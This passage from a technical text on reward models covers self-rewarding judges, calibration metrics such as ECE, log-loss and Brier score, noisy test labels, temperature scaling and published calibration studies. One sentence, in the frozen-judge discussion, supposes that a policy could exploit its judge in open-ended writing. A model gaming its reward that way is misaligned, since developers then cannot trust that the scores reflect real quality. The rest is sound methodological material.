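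Their process also samples several responses and keeps the best one as training data only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Such a threshold has to be set again for every new reward model, for the same reason that stored scores have to be re-anchored.

### When the judge changes too

In *self-rewarding* training, one language model writes the responses and also judges them. The model usually learns from its own judgments through DPO, so there is no separate reward model. Each round of training therefore changes both the judge and the responses.

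In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the pairs that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model selected over four iterations. They scored every response with the same outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, and found that the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more alike. Part of the decline in the score gap could come from changes in how the Llama model judges responses, since less accurate selection would also shrink the gap in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

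Their remedy takes most rejected responses from the initial model and looks for better chosen responses from a temporary, further-trained model. After two iterations, which used about as much computation as four ordinary ones, the policy had a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. Wider quality gaps between chosen and rejected responses make labels clearer, but a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the initial model's style. It would also be trained on few of the close comparisons between current responses that it must rank during policy training.

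A self-judging model can grow more confident without learning anything from outside. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a case where the reward is the log-probability of a response under the current policy. Each round fits the difference between two responses' rewards by squared error, so any constant added to both rewards cancels. If the fit is exact and the DPO constant $\beta$ is 1, a response that is at first twice as likely as its rival becomes four times as likely after one round and 16 times after two. As with pseudo-labels, the added confidence helps only if the likelier response is usually better.

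A frozen judge can remain accurate as the policy changes, at least on questions with right or wrong answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge once, on answers from four other language models, then used it to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Over the 25,600 answers in each run, the judge's predicted probabilities differed from the observed rate of correct answers by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. A small gap doesn't rule out the policy exploiting the judge in open-ended writing, where answers can't be checked against a key.

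If the judge does change, even pairwise labels no longer mean the same thing. Suppose a judge prefers the accurate summary to the fluent one in 80% of a fixed set of pairs, and its successor does so in 65%. Since the pairs are the same, the difference must come from the judge. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both gives a best-fitting probability of 0.725, which matches neither judge's rate. The same happens with human annotators when a developer rewrites their instructions, as Nie and colleagues did several times in response to new features and failures. A developer who records which judge or instructions produced each label can estimate a separate flip rate for each version, as RE-PO does for individual annotators. This works only if some trusted labels show which version is closer to the intended standard.

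## Checking calibration and stability

A developer who retrains a reward model after every label refresh should test each version the same way, on pairs that none of the versions trained on. The developer should split the data by prompt, so that responses to one prompt never appear in both the training and held-out sets, and use some of the held-out pairs to adjust settings and the rest for the final measurements. Using the same test pairs in every round makes the versions comparable, and adding pairs from the newest policy shows how well the model ranks the responses it will score next.

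### Four measures on ten pairs

*Accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Log-loss* is the average pairwise logistic loss, and the *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) requires sorting the predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, with an average prediction of $\bar p_b$ and an observed frequency of $f_b$, then

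$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert f_b-\bar p_b\rvert.$$

Suppose a reward model gives the higher-scoring response a 0.9 probability of being preferred in five test pairs and a 0.6 probability in five others. The labels favour that response in four of the first five pairs and three of the second five.

| Prediction for the model's favourite | Label agrees | Pairs | Log-loss per pair | Squared error per pair |
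|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 4 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | No | 1 | 2.303 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 3 | 0.511 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | No | 2 | 0.916 | 0.36 |

Accuracy is 70%, the log-loss is 0.609 and the Brier score is 0.205. For the confident half, the predicted probability is 0.9 and the observed frequency is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The other half has no gap, so the ECE, which averages the two, is 0.05.

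A model that gives every response the same score has a better ECE. It predicts 0.5 for every pair, so if the developer counts each pair in both orders, exactly half the labels are 1 and its ECE is zero. Its log-loss of 0.693 and Brier score of 0.25 show that it has learned nothing. A model that predicts 0.7 for the response it scores higher in all ten pairs also has an ECE of zero, although it doesn't distinguish safe predictions from doubtful ones. Its log-loss is 0.611 and its Brier score 0.210, both slightly worse than in the table. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports ECE but compares judges by log-loss and Brier score.

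Gaps of opposite sign inside one bin also cancel. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives a constructed example in which an extremely miscalibrated classifier has an ECE of 0.003.

Most preference datasets list the preferred response first, which distorts ECE because every label is 1 and the observed frequency is therefore 1 in every bin. A model that correctly predicts 0.9 for one response in each pair would put 90% of its predictions near 0.9 and 10% near 0.1, so its ECE would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 instead of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders with opposite labels. Counting both orders adds no information, so error bars should still use the original number of pairs. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the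 preferred item always comes second, and the calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

Even a perfectly calibrated model shows some calibration error on a finite test set. In a bin of 100 pairs with a true probability of 0.8, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.04 and differs from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore mean little unless the test set is large.

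### When the test labels are wrong

In the earlier example of pairs with a true probability of 0.9, the recorded labels favour A only 74% of the time at a flip rate of 20%. Measured against these labels, a model that correctly predicts 0.9 appears overconfident by 16 points, while a model that has fitted the noise and predicts 0.74 appears perfectly calibrated.

| | Model predicting 0.90 | Model predicting 0.74 |
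|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap, correct labels | 0 | 0.16 |
| Calibration gap, recorded labels | 0.16 | 0 |
| Log-loss, correct labels | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Log-loss, recorded labels | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Log-loss also favours the wrong model here. Accuracy on these pairs falls from 90% to 74% for both models. Uniform flips lower every model's accuracy, but with enough test pairs they don't change the models' ranking.

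One remedy is a clean audit set, which the developer may already have from estimating the flip rate. With 200 audited pairs and a true probability of 0.9, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish 0.90 from 0.74. But if the 200 pairs are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds 20 and the standard error at 0.9 rises to 7 points. An audit of this size can show whether the model is too confident overall, but not at which probabilities.

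The other remedy is to keep the noisy labels and correct the expected frequency with the flip formula, $e+(1-2e)p$, where $p$ is now the model's prediction. For a prediction of 0.9, the expected frequency is 0.74, so the gap disappears. This result depends on the estimated flip rate. If the developer assumes 15%, the expected frequency is 0.78, and the same model still looks 4 points too confident.

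A single mislabeling rate isn't enough when annotators mislabel close pairs more often than clear ones, because the close pairs collect in the bins near one half. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects accuracy bin by bin in a similar way. It points out that only the average noise in each bin matters, and that estimating this average is much easier than identifying which labels are wrong.

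The unbiased correction from the section on wrong labels applies the same idea to the log-loss, turning the first model's recorded 0.68 back into 0.33. The corrected loss has no lower bound, but this matters much less in testing because no model is being trained to minimise it.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) extends the correction to annotators whose error rates differ from one another and between the two labels. If an annotator records a 1 with probability $a$ when the true label is 0 and with probability $b$ when it is 1, the method replaces the recorded label $y$ with $(y-a)/(b-a)$, whose average equals the true frequency. Hanada and Futami prove that three annotators per example are enough to estimate the rates without clean labels, provided the annotators err independently and their error rates don't depend on the model's score. The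 method also assumes that each example has one correct label, so it would treat real disagreement about a pair of summaries as error.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because dividing by $b-a$, which is $1-2e$ for uniform flips, multiplies sampling errors by 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and by 5 at 40%. In one of Hanada and Futami's simulations, the corrected ECE estimate for a perfectly calibrated predictor was still off by an average of 0.013 with 8,000 examples.

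### Stretching and shrinking margins

*Temperature scaling* can often correct margins that are too large or too small without retraining the model. It divides every margin by one positive number $T$, so the predicted probability becomes $\sigma(m/T)$. The developer picks the $T$ with the lowest log-loss on held-out pairs. A value above 1 makes the model less confident, and a value below 1 makes it more confident.

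For the ten pairs above, the best value is about 1.54. The predictions of 0.9 become 0.81 and those of 0.6 become 0.57. The log-loss falls from 0.609 to 0.588 and the ECE from 0.05 to 0.02. But the predictions of 0.6 were exactly right before scaling and are now slightly too low, because a single number can't correct the large margins without changing the small ones. For the same reason, it can't fully undo the effect of flipped training labels.

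Temperature scaling never changes which response scores higher, so every wrongly ordered pair stays wrong. If the model ranks most pairs backwards, the log-loss keeps falling as the temperature $T$ grows and every predicted probability approaches one half.

A single temperature can also leave errors on one kind of prompt uncorrected, and the overall ECE can miss them. Suppose a model gives its preferred response a probability of 0.75 on both maths and chat prompts, but is right 60% of the time on maths and 90% on chat. With equal numbers of each, the overall frequency is 0.75, the ECE is zero and the best $T$ is 1. The problem appears only when maths and chat are measured separately. Fitting a separate temperature for each kind of prompt would then fix it, given enough labelled pairs of each.

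*Platt scaling* adds an offset, giving $\sigma(am+b)$. For margins between two responses, the offset should be zero, because otherwise the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B don't add up to 1. The offset is useful when the developer wants the probability that a single response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that blocking unsafe answers or routing requests between models requires such a step on top of a Bradley-Terry score. Without this step, the sigmoid of a widely used reward model's raw score predicted 0.90 where only 47% of the answers were correct (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*). A single offset can't remove shifts between prompts.

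The labels used to fit a recalibration method matter as much as the method. Hanada and Futami trained six kinds of classifier on four tabular datasets, then recalibrated them on labels from simulated annotators. On ACSIncome, an income-prediction dataset, temperature scaling on the uncorrected labels raised the true ECE from 6.6 to 12.2 points, while temperature scaling on corrected labels lowered it to 3.0. Correcting the labels didn't always help. On a medical-expenditure dataset, temperature scaling on corrected labels raised the ECE from 10.7 to 12.1 points, possibly because minimising log-loss with one parameter doesn't guarantee a lower ECE. Platt scaling on corrected labels lowered it to 3.4.

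They found the same reversal with real annotators, who sorted photographs that the researchers then grouped into animals and vehicles. Recalibrating on the uncorrected votes increased the ECE measured against the reference labels, but a developer who had only the votes would have seen an improvement, because the ECE measured against those votes fell from 2.8 to 0.5 points.

Expected calibration error can look normal when both the training and calibration labels are noisy. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), classifiers with clean labels were too confident, while those with noisy labels were too cautious.

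| Wrong labels | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

At 10% noise, the ECE is slightly lower than with clean labels, but the error has changed direction. Each noisy-label result comes from a single run, and the design doesn't separate the effects of noisy training and noisy temperature fitting. Developers should still report the direction of the error along with the ECE.

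*LWCal* (2026) tests a method that weights noisy calibration labels by their loss. The method improved calibration on tabular data at noise rates of 10% to 30%, but at 40% the original classifier had the best log-loss. At that level, the paper recommends collecting cleaner labels or modelling the noise.

### When order is enough

Calibration doesn't matter if the developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, because that choice depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model trained with a symmetric loss, which preserves order but not probabilities, is adequate for this.

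Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of reward differences, but adjusting the usual KL penalty can offset a change in their overall scale. Dividing all rewards by $T$ has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty's strength by $T$, so a developer who tunes the penalty anyway gains nothing from temperature scaling alone. A single penalty strength cannot correct uneven errors, because a reward model that exaggerates margins on chat but not on maths pushes the policy harder on chat.

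Calibration matters when the developer adds rewards from different models. Suppose that, when both models are calibrated, a helpfulness model scores response A 1.0 higher than B and a safety model scores B 1.5 higher than A, so B wins by 0.5. If the helpfulness model's margin were inflated to 2.0, A would win by 0.5. An *ensemble*, which measures uncertainty by the spread between several models' scores, also needs those scores to share a zero point, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that centres them.

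Thresholds also require calibrated probabilities. A developer who accepts pseudo-labels with a predicted probability of at least 0.8 expects at most 20% of them to be wrong, but if predictions of 0.8 are correct only 70% of the time, up to 30% are wrong. If the predictions become soft labels for the next round, the new model learns the old model's miscalibration. For example, if the correct probability is 0.8 and the old model predicts 0.9, the new model learns a margin of 2.20 instead of 1.39.

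### Calibration across published reward models

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each test item has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted the four scores into probabilities of being the best response, pooled these over all items and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins. They left out the benchmark's Ties category, where several responses can be correct.

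The better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, while a small slip in a calculation makes the whole answer wrong.

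Part of the correlation may be automatic. If a model puts almost all its probability on one response and is right with frequency $a$, its ECE in this design is $(1-a)/2$, or 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. Among very confident models, ECE is therefore just another measure of accuracy. Fitting a single temperature to each model before comparing them would reduce this effect, but Thies and colleagues don't report doing this.

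The formula printed by Thies and colleagues divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, and for scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 the formula gives "probabilities" of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Taking exponentials first gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The missing exponentials may be only a typo, but anyone repeating the study should check the code. Thies and colleagues also prove that calibrated probabilities for the best response don't guarantee calibrated probabilities for pairs, which the pairwise loss fits.

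*RewardUQ* measured pairwise calibration directly. Models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on RewardBench. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near one half and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. The researchers required an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data when choosing settings, so an ordinary training run may produce a less well-calibrated model. Neither study trained a policy.

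### Calibrated judges as rewards

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* connects calibration to a trained policy by comparing two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. Each judge estimates the probability that a maths solution is correct. One takes this probability from a specially trained output layer, and the other takes it from the language model's ordinary next-word probabilities. The researchers applied the same Platt scaling to both, using 1,024 labelled answers. For the first judge, this scaling turns a raw probability of 0.80 into 0.71. They then froze the judges and trained a policy with each for 100 steps.

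During training, the first judge had about half the calibration error of the second and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with the second's 0.106. The policies' accuracy on 500 held-out maths problems differed much less.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Less calibrated judge | 75.5% |
| Better calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

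The better calibrated judge's lead of 1.3 points over the less calibrated one comes from one training run per judge, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +3.1 and a p-value of 0.16. The researchers, who were testing their own company's judge, make no claim about which judge trains a better policy. Even a clear lead wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause, because the better calibrated judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often. A cleaner test would train policies with the same judge before and after recalibration, changing its probabilities but not its ranking of answers.

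The difference is small partly because the training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem. In 57% of the groups, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so better ranking within a group could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

The judge's calibration also depended on the problems. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The resulting policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key. On programming tasks, when the judge's raw probability was above 0.9, the answer was correct only 74% of the time. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. A developer should therefore repeat the calibration check whenever the prompts change, even if the judge stays frozen.

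### Reading the symptoms

Most failures show up early in a few metrics recorded at every checkpoint and after every label refresh. These are accuracy, log-loss, the average and largest margins, the mean score on fixed reference responses, the average distance of the labels from one half, and, for a categorical output, the probability in the outermost bins.

Log-loss and accuracy are most useful together. If every margin in the ten-pair example doubles, accuracy stays at 70%, but log-loss rises from 0.61 to 0.79, which is worse than predicting one half for every pair. But when test labels are noisy, log-loss can also rise because the model is correctly becoming more confident, so the developer should look at the audited pairs before changing anything.

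| Symptom | Likely causes | Changes to try |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-loss rises while accuracy stays flat | Overconfidence on pairs the model gets wrong, or noise in the test labels | Measure log-loss on audited pairs. If it rises there too, return to an earlier checkpoint, train for fewer epochs or fit a temperature. |
| Margins grow without limit | One hard label per pair, the unbiased correction, or too high an assumed flip rate | Use soft labels or penalise squared scores. Replace the unbiased correction with the channel correction, and estimate the flip rate again. |
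| Mean score jumps after a refresh | A new zero point if margins on the fixed pairs are unchanged; otherwise a new scale, judge, set of instructions or mix of data | Centre scores on fixed reference responses and reset thresholds. If margins have changed, match the scales and compare old and new labels on the same pairs. |
| Labels drift to one half | Too high a label rate in iterative data smoothing, or responses that really are closer in quality | Lower the label rate, stop earlier or give the original labels a fixed weight. Audit some of the close pairs. |
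| Predictions pile up at the end of the bin range | Too narrow a range, which clips the targets, or HL-Gauss curves that extend past the last bin | Count the clipped targets, widen the range and add bins beyond both ends. |
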